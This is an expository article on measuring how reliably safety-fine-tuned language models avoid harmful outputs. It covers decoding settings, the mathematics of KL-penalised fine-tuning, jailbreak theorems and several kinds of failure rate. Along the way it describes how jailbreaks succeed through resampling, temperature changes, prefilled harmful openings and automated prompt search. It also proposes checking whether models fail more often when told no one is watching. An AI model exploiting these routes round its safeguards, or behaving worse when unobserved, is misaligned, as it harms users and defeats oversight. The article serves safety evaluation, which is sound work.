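# Measuring how reliably fine-tuned language models avoid undesired outputs across repeated samples

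## How safety fine-tuning changes what a model is likely to say

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a given text, called the prompt. To answer a user, the software running the model draws one continuation at random according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can get a different response each time. The model's output distribution for a prompt is the set of probabilities it assigns to all possible responses under fixed settings.

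Language models are first trained on very large collections of text, which include abuse, falsehoods and instructions for crimes. A model that has had only this training, called a pretrained or base model, will reproduce some of that material. Developers then apply safety fine-tuning, which is further training that makes desired responses more likely and undesired ones less likely. A response is a failure if it meets a written definition of the undesired behaviour, and a prompt's failure probability is the chance that one sampled response to it is a failure.

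Safety fine-tuning lowers the chance of an undesired output but doesn't eliminate it, and a low chance is hard to estimate from a few samples. If a prompt has a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, a single test will show no failure 99.9% of the time. Yet if 1,000 users send that prompt, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them gets a failure. Measuring reliability therefore means estimating the failure probability, which requires some knowledge of how the model generates a response.

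### Drawing a response

A model builds its response from tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its vocabulary typically holds between ten thousand and a hundred thousand of them (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*). At each step, the network processes the prompt and everything generated so far, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats the process until it draws a marker that ends the response. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it.

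The softmax uses exponentials, which are never zero. It therefore gives some probability even to tokens that make no sense as the next word, as *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) points out.

Developers can adjust these probabilities before sampling, or avoid sampling altogether by using greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token and so gives one fixed response per prompt. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, that this response may not be the most probable one overall, because a less likely first word can lead to a very likely continuation. Greedy decoding can also cause a safety test to miss harmful answers. If a refusal starts with a token of probability 0.6 and a harmful answer with one of probability 0.4, greedy decoding always produces the refusal, while sampling from the unadjusted probabilities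 would produce the harmful answer about 40% of the time.

Temperature is a setting that divides every logit by a number before the softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, lower values sharpen them, and higher values flatten them. This division raises the ratio between any two token probabilities to the power of one over the temperature. If the opening token of a refusal has probability 0.99 at temperature 1 and the opening token of a compliant answer has 0.01, the compliant opening drops to about 1 in 9,800 at temperature 0.5 and rises to about 9% at temperature 2.

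Truncated sampling excludes unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens at each step, sets the probabilities of the rest to zero and rescales those that remain. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the set grows when probability is spread over many tokens and shrinks when it is concentrated on a few. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced top-p to deal with the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up too often. In the example above, top-p with p at 0.95 keeps only the refusal token and so rules out the compliant opening, while top-k with any k above 1 still allows it.

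So the chance of a compliant opening went from zero to 9% while the model's weights stayed the same. A failure probability depends on both the model and its decoding settings, so it is undefined unless both are specified. *BEAVER* (2025), which presents a method for computing bounds on such probabilities, likewise notes that the decoding settings define the distribution a bound covers. The effect of a setting also can't be safely inferred from the probabilities of whole responses, because temperature and truncation act on one token at a time. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) notes that such local changes do not generally yield the most probable whole sequence.

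### Two kinds of fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, people write or select good responses to a set of prompts, including refusals of harmful requests, and training raises the probability of those responses token by token. Because probabilities sum to one, the total probability of all other responses falls. Training uses only the good examples and sets no target for the probability of any particular harmful response, so how far that probability falls depends on how the network generalises from those examples.

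In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model, a second network that learns from human comparisons which texts people prefer and gives each text a score. The language model then generates its own responses, and training shifts its probabilities towards those with high scores. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if training maximises only the score, the optimal model puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. In practice, training towards this optimum makes responses less fluent and less varied.

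The usual remedy is a penalty for drifting from the base model. The measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: draw responses from the new model, take for each the logarithm of its new probability over its base probability, and average. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(new model, base model)

where β sets the price of drift. A small β lets the reward dominate, and a large β holds the model near its starting point. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut that learns from the human comparisons without a separate reward model, starts from the same objective.

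### What the optimum does to unsafe responses

The penalised objective has an exact solution, which Korbak and colleagues derive for a given prompt:

new probability = base probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) rewrites the objective for any candidate model as β(log Z − D), where D is the divergence of the candidate from the distribution just given. Log Z does not depend on the candidate, and D is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective therefore has its only maximum at that distribution.

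Every factor in the formula is positive as long as the reward is finite. At the optimum, this kind of fine-tuning therefore changes the probabilities of responses the base model could produce, without making any of them impossible.

The share of responses that stay unsafe at the optimum can be calculated from the base model's unsafe share, the reward gap and β. Suppose 20% of the base model's responses to a prompt are unsafe, all safe responses earn the same reward, all unsafe ones earn 1 less, and β is 0.1. The base odds of unsafe to safe are 1 to 4. Fine-tuning to the optimum divides these odds by exp(1/0.1), about 22,000, so they become about 1 to 88,000, and about 1 response in 90,000 is unsafe. If the reward gap is 0.2 instead, the divisor is exp(0.2/0.1), about 7.4, and about 3% of responses are unsafe.

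| Reward gap between safe and unsafe responses | Unsafe share at the optimum (base share 20%, β = 0.1) |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | about 1 in 90,000 |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 600 |
| 0.2 | about 1 in 31 |
| 0 | 1 in 5 |
| −0.2 | about 2 in 3 |

In the last row, the reward model wrongly scores the unsafe responses slightly higher than the safe ones. Korbak and colleagues warn that a reward model is always a proxy for human preferences, and that training can exploit its errors.

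The optimal unsafe share stays above zero because, as the share shrinks, the extra divergence for each further unit removed grows without limit, while the reward for removing it stays the same. The optimum is where β times the extra divergence equals the extra reward, which happens when the odds have shifted by a factor of exp(gap/β). This is true even though the total penalty for removing every unsafe response is small. In the 20% case, a model that did so and kept the safe responses in their old proportions would have a divergence of only 0.22 from the base, which at β = 0.1 lowers the reward by 0.022.

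Suppression depends exponentially on the gap, so it is very uneven across prompts. A blatant request for bomb instructions probably produces a wide gap between refusing and complying. A medical question where the dangerous answer reads much like the helpful one may produce a narrow gap. Suppose 99% of prompts have a gap of 1 and 1% have a gap of 0.2. The per-response failure rate, meaning the failure probability averaged over the prompts, is then about 1 in 3,000, and the narrow-gap prompts account for about 97% of failures. An estimate from a test set without those prompts would be about thirty times too low.

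The fine-tuned model's rate of unsafe responses also depends on the base model's rate, though less steeply than on the gap. With a gap of 1, if the base model responds unsafely to a prompt 1% of the time, the fine-tuned model does so about once in 2.2 million samples. If the base model's rate is 80%, the fine-tuned model's rate is about 1 in 5,500.

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, used this dependence to design a training method. For harmful prompts, they anchored the penalty to the base model's behaviour under a safer version of the prompt, which lowers the unsafe share that the formula starts from. Applied to direct preference optimisation on a small open model, the change cut the average success rate of a range of attacks from 42.0% to 37.0% on one benchmark and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another. These drops are consistent with the formula, but their sizes are harder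 to interpret because Su and colleagues tested with greedy decoding. The figures count prompts whose single fixed response was harmful and do not measure the rest of the output distribution.

### Where trained models depart from the optimum

These numbers do not predict how a real model will behave. Dymetman separates two obstacles: the network may be unable to represent the optimal distribution, and training may fail to find the best distribution the network can represent.

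A toy experiment illustrates the first. The vocabulary had three tokens, every text was three tokens long, and a text earned a reward of 1 if its first and last tokens matched. The model conditioned each token only on the previous one, so it could not represent the optimum, which spreads probability over nine valid texts. With the reward gap at ten times β, as in the first row of the table, training put 97% of the probability on a single text. The trained model's outputs were nearly always valid but had lost almost all of their variety. A safety-tuned model might similarly collapse onto a few stock refusals, and its share of unsafe outputs could then be higher or lower than the formula gives.

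In real models, safety fine-tuning seems to have its largest effect on the first few tokens of a response. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and fine-tuned versions of two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, token by token along harmful answers. The two versions differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less after that. On 330 harmful instructions, the fine-tuned Llama opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Such an opening can prevent many harmful responses even without fine-tuning. The base Llama gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 16.4% when the researchers made its responses start with "I cannot". When they started the fine-tuned models' responses with the first tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful completions rose from near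 zero to over 50%.

Suppose that after a harmful opening the base model would turn back and refuse 1% of the time, and that the reward model scores such a recovery as safe. With a gap of 1 and β at 0.1, the formula raises the recovery rate at the optimum to more than 99%. The tested models recovered far less often. Qi and colleagues suggest a reason. Reinforcement learning scores responses that the model itself generates, and once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never generates harmful openings, so training rarely penalises what follows them. The tested models are small and date from 2023 and 2024. Newer ones may recover better, particularly where developers train on responses that begin badly and then turn back. If a model's safety depends mainly on the first few tokens sampled, one unlucky token can lead to continuations whose probabilities fine-tuning barely changed.

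Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, set aside the details of training and start from the fact that unsafe responses remain possible. They call fine-tuning "support-preserving" if every response with a positive probability before it still has a positive probability afterwards. They argue that some harm must remain after fine-tuning of this kind, even behind a safety filter that can query the model only a limited number of times. They state that they do not claim alignment is impossible.

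Under untruncated sampling, every model meets this definition, because the softmax gives every string a probability above zero, both before and after fine-tuning. This includes models whose failures are too rare ever to be observed. For example, a particular 100-token string whose tokens each have probability 1 in 100,000 comes up on average once in 10^500 samples. A failure probability above zero therefore doesn't distinguish one model from another, but the size of that probability does.

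### The theorem that jailbreaking is unavoidable

According to two theorems, someone who controls the prompt can always choose one that brings the unsafe behaviour back, or "jailbreaks" the model.

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) treats a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part, with the ill-behaved part holding a small weight. Each sentence in the prompt that is typical of the ill-behaved part shifts the odds further towards it. If the two parts remain distinguishable however long the text becomes, a long enough prompt will make the model behave like its ill-behaved part, however small that part's initial weight, provided it is above zero. The required length grows only with the logarithm of the initial odds. If those odds are 1 to 90,000 and each sentence multiplies them by e (about 2.7), twelve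 sentences are enough to give the ill-behaved part at least equal weight. The argument's weak point is its premise, because a trained network need not behave like a mixture whose parts stay separate and respond to evidence in this way, and fine-tuning could teach it to discount exactly such prompts.

Su and colleagues prove the theorem that they label "Jailbreak is unavoidable". They split each prompt into a concept (what it asks about) and a query (how it asks), and let the attacker change only the query. For a harmful concept they take the list of all responses that the model might give and describe its behaviour by the probability of each. The model counts as jailbroken if the harmful responses together reach a threshold probability p, which means that an attacker needs about 1/p tries to collect one. The theorem then rests on two main assumptions:

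- The model's possible responses are nearly all meaningful, and fine-tuning has not eliminated the harmful ones.
- By rewording the query, the attacker can shift the output distribution towards the harmful region by up to a distance ε.

Under these assumptions, the probability that a jailbreak exists is at least

1 − γ × (1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1)))

Here n is the number of possible responses and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The quantity a grows with the number of harmful responses on the list and falls as p rises. The factor γ describes how strongly training concentrates models in the part of the safe region that the attacker cannot reach, compared with scattering them evenly over all possible output distributions. The probability is over the models that training could produce, not the chance that a given attack works or that a given response is harmful.

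With 10,000 possible responses, half of them harmful, and p at 1%, a comes to about 490. The term 1 − Φ is then so close to zero that the bound looks like certainty. The term is this small because very few of all conceivable output distributions keep harmful responses below 1%, but safety training is meant to produce those few. If training reliably places models in the unreachable part of the safe region, γ becomes so large that its product with 1 − Φ is at least 1, and the theorem guarantees only a probability of at least zero. Su and colleagues say the result holds as long as training has not concentrated the model in an extremely safe area, but whether training has done so is what is in dispute.

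Read literally, the first assumption fails under untruncated sampling, because every string is possible and nearly all strings are nonsense. It can hold only if strings of negligible probability are excluded, but a well-trained model may also give many harmful responses negligible probability, which would exclude them too. To support the claim that harmful responses survive fine-tuning, Su and colleagues cite experiments that extracted such responses from several models just by changing the decoding settings, which is good evidence about those models.

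The second assumption sets a number, ε, for how far rewording a prompt can shift the model's probabilities, which is the main empirical question. A model that is unsafe once in 90,000 responses needs a shift of about 0.02 (adding up the absolute changes in probability over all responses) to reach a threshold of 1%. Only testing can show whether a clever rewording achieves that. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may not fully account for conversations of several turns, and that what counts as harmful depends on context.

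Many jailbreaks exist, and both theorems give reasons to expect them. But neither theorem gives a failure rate for ordinary users' prompts.

### Three different claims

Reports on safety fine-tuning tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that failures became rarer. It is based on comparing two models, or one model before and after training, using the same prompts, settings and judge (the person, rule or model that decides whether a response is a failure). In the worked example, it holds both for the prompt whose failure rate fell from 20% to 3% and for the prompt whose rate fell to 1 in 90,000.

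A stronger claim is that the failure rate lies below a stated bound, say 1 in 10,000. Only the second of those two prompts meets this bound. The claim applies to one model and is meaningful only for a stated set of prompts and stated decoding settings. A service that sends a million responses a day with a failure rate of 1 in 90,000 would meet the bound and still produce about eleven failures daily.

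The third claim is that a particular response is safe. A failure rate cannot establish this because it doesn't identify which responses fail. Most responses from a model that fails 3% of the time have nothing wrong with them, and even if a model fails only once in 90,000 times, the response in question could be that failure. To support the claim, someone has to check the response against a stated condition or generate it by a method that cannot violate that condition.

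## Choosing which failure rate to measure

"Failure rate" can mean the share of responses that fail or the share of prompts that produce at least one failure, and the two can differ tenfold for the same test. Suppose a tester sends 200 prompts to a model and samples 50 responses to each, for 10,000 in all. Forty responses are true failures, and they all come from eight prompts, five from each. Then 0.4% of responses failed, but 4% of prompts produced at least one failure. Which rate to use depends on who will be sampling from the model and how many responses they will draw. Later sections return to this example.

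### One response to an ordinary user

The basic quantity is p, the failure probability of a single prompt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls it the "elicitation probability". A tester estimates it by sampling many responses to the prompt and taking the share that fail. In the running example, the estimate is 5/50, or 10%, for each of the eight prompts and zero for the other 192, although 50 clean responses don't prove that a prompt never fails.

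Averaging p over a set of N prompts gives

per-response failure rate = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

If every prompt gets the same number of responses, the share of all responses that failed estimates this rate. The rate is the right figure for someone who sends one prompt and reads one answer, as long as the test prompts resemble the ones that person would send. Multiplying it by the number of requests gives the expected number of failures.

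Industry benchmarks often lead with this rate. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that 11.08% of responses were unsafe under ordinary test prompts and 18.65% under adversarial prompts, which are designed to get round safety training. Both figures are averages over systems as well as prompts, so they hide differences between systems. Three systems had a lower unsafe rate under the adversarial prompts than under the ordinary ones.

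One response per prompt is enough to estimate the average without bias, but it is a poor way to find out which prompts are dangerous. If the eight prompts in the running example each fail 10% of the time, a tester who samples each of the 200 prompts once has a 43% chance of seeing no failures. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that a single response gives 7.6% of prompts the wrong label (safe or unsafe), and recommends drawing at least three per prompt. Three may be enough for a prompt that usually fails, but they would miss a prompt with a 10% failure probability about 73% of the time.

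### Repeated tries at the same prompt

A user who gets a refusal can ask again. If each try is independent and p stays the same, the chance that k tries produce no failure is (1 − p)^k. Averaging over prompts gives two rates that always add up to one:

success on all k tries = average of (1 − p)^k

at-least-one-in-k rate = average of 1 − (1 − p)^k

The second is the rate for a persistent user, and it can climb quickly as k grows.

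Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured the effect of repeated sampling on Llama 2 7B, a small, old open model. They sent it 50 harmful requests in their original wording. When they drew one response to each request, none failed. When they drew 100, half of the requests produced at least one failure, according to a language model judge. A cruder judge, which looked only for refusal phrases, gave a figure of 100%, so the result also depends heavily on the choice of judge.

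That 50% is the share of requests that produced at least one failure. It could come from as few as 25 failures among the 5,000 responses, a per-response rate of 0.5%. Calculating either rate from the other requires knowing how the failures were spread across the requests. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the at-least-one rate against the number of tries.

The running example already contains such a curve. For any k up to 50, the tester can calculate the chance that k randomly selected responses to a prompt include a failure, then average over the prompts. The result is 0.4% for one try, 2.8% for ten and 4% for 50. Calculating the curve from the 0.4% average alone would greatly overestimate the failure rate at 50 tries. If all 200 prompts had a failure probability of 0.4%, about 18% of them would produce a failure within 50 tries.

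Success on all k tries is the natural measure when every run has to be right, as in an automated process that no one checks. Benchmarks of ability have more often used pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of k answers is correct. More tries can only raise pass@k and lower the rate of success on all k.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) shows, outside safety, that a model can be right 97% of the time and still be unreliable on a noticeable share of tasks. The benchmark has 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models gave the right answer on 96% to 98% of single tries, and each solved every family at least once when allowed four. When a family counted only if the model was right consistently, across repeated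 tries and all the variants, the same five averaged 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and the strict score ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. These scores don't describe easy questions in general, because the seed questions were chosen from those that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries.

### A whole deployment

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to think about n requests from many people. Jones and colleagues define two quantities for this purpose:

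worst prompt among n = the largest of p₁, p₂, …, pₙ

chance of any failure over n requests = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The second quantity assumes one response to each request, and is the one to use when even a single failure would be a disaster. With the same mix of requests as in the running example, 1,000 requests have a 98% chance of producing at least one failure.

The worst prompt matters most to a developer looking for something to fix, and to anyone worried that users will share a prompt that triggers failures. In the running example, it has an estimated failure probability of 10%, so a user who found it would need about 22 tries for a 90% chance of at least one failure. The worst prompt's failure probability can only stay the same or rise as n grows, because a larger set of requests may include a worse prompt. Jones and colleagues point out that evaluation sets typically hold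 hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models handle billions a day. The worst prompt in a test is therefore likely to have a lower failure probability than the worst one in use, and estimating the difference requires a forecast.

### Two models with the same average

Suppose model A fails 1% of the time on every prompt, while model B always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest.

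| Quantity | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Per-response failure rate | 1% | 1% |
| At-least-one-in-100 rate | 63% | 1% |
| Success on all 100 tries | 37% | 99% |
| Worst prompt among a very large number | 1% | 100% |
| Chance of any failure over 100 independent requests | 63% | 63% |

An ordinary user faces the same risk from both models. A persistent user with one particular request will probably get a failure from A and almost certainly won't from B. A persistent user who doesn't care which request works, and who can search for a bad prompt, may prefer B, because that prompt will work every time. B is probably also easier to repair, since the developer can look for the bad prompts and train on them, whereas A has none.

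The last row is the same for both models because each request draws a new prompt from the whole population. The chance of at least one failure in n requests is therefore 1 − (1 − average p)^n, which depends only on the average per-response failure rate. The average is safe to use for this purpose, but it is misleading when applied to repeated tries at the same prompt.

A and B are also the two extremes. For a given average failure rate, the at-least-one-in-k rate is highest when all prompts have the same failure probability and lowest when each prompt either always fails or never does. If the average is 1%, the rate at k = 100 must be between 1% and 63%. In the running example, the average is 0.4%, so the rate at k = 50 must be between 0.4% and 18%. The actual rate of 4% is nearer the low end because the failures are concentrated on a few prompts.

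A test that takes one response from each randomly chosen prompt cannot tell A from B, however many prompts it uses, because in both cases each response independently has a 1% chance of being a failure. Telling them apart requires several responses to the same prompt.

### A published comparison of two different rates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the choice of rate may have decided the result. The Microsoft Research group revisited a 2023 study that had compared two methods of getting harmful answers from a safety-tuned Llama 2 model.

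One method kept the prompts unchanged and varied the decoding settings. It drew eight responses to each prompt under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model selected the one it rated most harmful. The method counted as successful on that prompt if the judge also rated the selected response harmful. The other method ran a 500-step automated search for text to add to the prompt, then drew a single response. The study reported success rates of 0.89 for varying the settings and 0.31 for the search, and concluded that varying the settings was more effective.

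The first figure is close to the rate of getting at least one failure in 392 tries, and the second is a one-shot rate, based on one response per prompt. A prompt that fails 1% of the time will produce at least one failure in 392 tries 98% of the time. If all prompts were alike, a failure probability of about 0.6% would give a score of 0.89. The comparison therefore can't show which method makes a harmful response more likely. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have counted the search method as successful if any of 392 of the 500 prompts it tried along the way had succeeded.

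They then repeated the experiment with the same 100 prompts on two sizes of Llama 2, drawing 49 responses to each prompt under each setting. The one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures. That is below the 0.31 reported for the search method, so a like-for-like comparison might have reversed the ranking. The at-least-one-in-49 rate, by contrast, rose with higher temperatures and looser truncation.

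As the temperature rose, many prompts became less likely to fail, while others went from a failure probability of practically zero to one slightly above it. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but the at-least-one rate went up because even a small failure probability can produce a failure in 49 tries. Raising the temperature therefore made Llama 2 less like imaginary model B and more like model A. With an average failure rate of 20%, the at-least-one-in-49 rate can be anywhere from 20% to nearly 100%.

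### Resampling compared with prompt search

If repeated sampling alone can raise a success rate this much, some of the success of more elaborate methods may also come from the number of tries. In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) tested this with five automated methods of searching for prompts that break a model's safety training, using 100 harmful requests and four open models with one to eight billion parameters. They kept the prompts from every step of each search and sampled many responses to each prompt, so they could separate the effect of a better prompt from the effect of another try.

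Most of the methods barely improved the prompts as the search went on. One clearly improved them, and a second did so to a lesser extent. One step of search also took between 35 and 392 times as much computation as sampling one more response.

The number of samples also changed which model looked safer. When Beyer and colleagues drew one response per request after 250 steps of the most effective search, the small model Gemma 3 1B failed on 20% of requests and Llama 3.1 8B failed on 37%. With 50 responses per request, Gemma failed on 87% and Llama on 79%. They also tested a version of Llama 2 trained to return to a refusal after a bad start, a kind of training meant to correct the weakness that Qi and colleagues described. It failed on 4% of requests with one response and on 52% with 50.

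Prompt search is still useful. Against Llama 3.1 8B, sampling 50 responses to each unmodified request produced at least one failure on 46% of requests, and sampling 1,000 raised that to only 65%. The best search combined with 50 responses reached 84%. Searching and sampling add to each other, so a test that leaves out either will probably make a model look safer than it is.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar pattern in an earlier study that compared 17 methods on 160 prompts. The study gave each method about 50 tries per prompt but gave the unmodified prompts only one. On Llama 2 7B, the unmodified prompts scored 31% with one try and 83% with 50 tries at a temperature of 2. The best method's reported score was 88%, and most of the others scored below 60%. The comparison is rough because the two sets of figures come from different judges. The 83% also overstates the danger, because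 some of the supposedly harmful prompts were requests for things no worse than tips on using adult dating apps.

The scores at such high temperatures may be unreliable. When Beyer and colleagues sampled unmodified requests from Llama 3.1 8B, the rate of getting at least one failure in 1,000 samples peaked at a temperature near 1, then dropped sharply because the responses stopped making sense. That drop would not appear in the scores if the judge counted harmful-sounding nonsense as a failure. The two studies used different models and judges, so it isn't clear how much of the rise that the Microsoft group saw came from counting nonsense as failures.

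### Who draws the samples

One objection to at-least-one rates is that they exaggerate ordinary risk, because hardly anyone sends the same request 100 times. A model reported to "fail on half of harmful requests" may give only one bad response in 200, and most users will never see one.

The objection is right about a single user who asks once, and the per-response rate is the one to report for that user. But the number of tries depends on who is drawing the samples, which the tester does not control. One person may regenerate an answer many times, a thousand people may each ask the same question once, or a program may retry automatically until it gets a response it can use. In each case the model produces many responses to one prompt.

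The best failure rate to measure also depends on the kind of harm. If a wrong medical answer hurts only the person who reads it, total harm grows with the number of failures, so the per-response failure rate times the number of requests measures it well. If one set of working instructions for a weapon is enough to cause the harm, and its recipient can share it, the chance of at least one failure is a better measure. Even then, 100 tries help less if the person asking can't tell a correct answer from an incorrect one.

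*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes this with a simple model of incoming requests. A share h of requests are harmful, and benign requests never lead to a failure. The paper then separates the case where every harmful request is a fresh draw from the case where all of them are tries at a single harmful request. In the first case, the chance of any failure over N requests is

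1 − (1 − h × average p)^N

where the average is over harmful requests. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful and that the average p is 1%. Over 10,000 requests the chance of any failure is about 10%, and over a million it is above 99.99%. It doesn't matter whether the model resembles A or B.

In the second case, the difference between A and B matters a great deal. A million requests include about 1,000 harmful ones, all asking for the same thing. If the model resembles A, the chance of at least one failure is still above 99.99%. If it resembles B, the chance is 1%, which is the probability that this request is among the requests the model fails on.

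Some developers now report both rates. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers a model from the company Reflection, which commissioned the testing firm Gray Swan to run an automated attacker against it. The attacker made up to 200 attempts at each of a set of scenarios. The report gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, to measure whether a determined attacker can get through, the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded. Attempts rarely succeeded in any area. But while the attacker broke fewer than half of the scenarios for biological and chemical weapons, it broke most of those in the other areas, which included cyberattacks and influence operations. Someone who read only the share of successful attempts would think the model about equally safe in all areas.

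The attacker changed its approach between attempts and deliberately explored approaches that failed. Its attempts were therefore not repeated draws with a fixed p, so the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k doesn't relate the two figures. Beam's weights are also public, so anyone can run the model on their own machines, where Reflection can't limit the number of tries. The any-attempt figure is therefore probably more relevant to serious misuse.

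NIST, the US standards agency, reached similar conclusions from experiments on agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while it works. NIST found that testing over several attempts may give more realistic results, and it recommends looking at individual tasks as well as the overall average.

Readers often can't tell which rate a published report gives. Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions of "attack success rate" were frequently ambiguous and that the code released with a study often omitted the calculation. Converting one rate to another afterwards is usually impossible without detailed records. For example, the rate for a single try can't be calculated from the share of prompts that failed within 50 tries. A tester who stores the verdict on every response, along with its prompt and decoding settings, can calculate both the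 per-response rate and the at-least-one rate for any k up to the number of responses drawn.

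## Choosing prompts and sampling settings

A measured failure rate applies only to the prompts and settings used to measure it. To estimate how often a product will fail in use, testers should send it the requests users are likely to send, in the users' own words, under the product's own instructions and decoding settings. A bad choice of any of these can make the measured rate too low, sometimes by a factor of thousands.

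### What the prompt set stands for

Most published safety tests use benchmarks of harmful requests. These represent attempts to misuse a model, so they give little information about failures on innocent requests. The mix of topics also affects the results. *The Instability of Safety* used 876 harmful prompts from a public dataset and drew 20 responses to each from four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. A judge labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance, and a prompt counted as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses got the same label. Of the 112 prompts that asked for copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 prompts about self-harm. Leaving out the copyright requests, which made up 13% of the set, would have made the same models look much steadier.

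Testers can guard against this by reporting each category separately. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) used five prompts from each of 18 risk categories, 90 in all. A balanced set makes categories easier to compare, but its average gives each category the same weight, whatever its share of real requests. To estimate the failure rate for a deployed service, a tester needs prompts from real traffic or weights that reflect it. With only five prompts per category, a single bad one can also move the category's failure rate by up to 20 percentage points.

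### Wording

A test usually includes only one wording of each request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much the probability of failure depends on that wording. They asked the language model Grok-3 to write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark, none meant to get around safety training. Grok-3 refused to reword four requests related to biosecurity, which left 309. The researchers then estimated the failure probability of every version by importance sampling, a method for measuring rates too low to observe directly.

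Rewording could shift the failure probability by several orders of magnitude. The paper gives these figures for two randomly chosen requests:

| Subject of the request | Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demeaning someone over their gender | Phi-4 | 5 in a trillion | 0.15% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 in 7 million | 0.14% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 14% |
| Spreading xenophobia | Phi-4 | 1 in 1.1 million | 19% |
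| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 in 7.7 million | 28% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 in 5,000 | 45% |

The smallest of these numbers are too low to check by ordinary sampling, and the highest of 25 estimates tends to be too high. But when Angell and colleagues used ordinary sampling on the rewordings with the highest estimates, harmful responses appeared sooner, and the results roughly matched the estimates.

Testing only one wording of a request can therefore give a badly wrong estimate of how often a model fails on it. If the worst rewording of the xenophobia request makes Llama fail 28% of the time, a user who picks one of the 25 rewordings at random faces a failure probability of at least 1.1%, even if the other 24 never fail. The estimate from the original wording is 1 in 7.7 million. A tester who drew 1,000 responses to the original would almost certainly see no failures, whereas 40 responses to each of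 the 25 rewordings would probably include about eleven failures from the worst one alone.

In the running example, the tester could replace the 200 prompts with 40 requests, each worded five ways. That would cover fewer subjects, so the better split depends on whether failures vary more between subjects or between wordings, which the tester can check with a small pilot test.

### The system prompt

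Developers usually place a system prompt before the conversation, which is a set of instructions that the user doesn't normally see. It may give the model a role, rules or information about the product. *The Instability of Safety* used no system prompt, so its results describe open models run without added instructions and may not apply to products built on the same models.

System prompts can change behaviour enough that researchers use them to produce failures on purpose. To collect examples of flattery and invented facts, Angell and colleagues used system prompts that encouraged each behaviour, and contrasted the results with responses under an ordinary helpful system prompt. A product's system prompt may have a similar but milder effect, for instance if it tells the model never to disappoint a customer. It may also make the model safer. A test that leaves out the system prompt will miss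 either effect, and a developer who later edits the prompt can no longer rely on the old failure rate.

The prompt may also make it obvious that the model is being tested. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) propose in *Stochastic CHAOS* sending each request in two versions, one stating that a safety team will audit the response and one stating that nobody will see it. If a model fails more often on the second version, an obvious test will probably underestimate its failures in ordinary use. The paper's tables contain simulated values, so they don't show how large this difference is in real models.

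### Greedy decoding compared with 10,000 samples

Many safety tests take one greedy response per prompt. Angell and colleagues compared this practice with heavy sampling. They sent the 313 StrongREJECT requests, in their original wording, to five open models that had been through safety fine-tuning. For each request, each model generated one greedy response and 10,000 responses at temperature 1, about 15.7 million sampled responses in all. A small language model trained for the benchmark scored each response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and responses that scored 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

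| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
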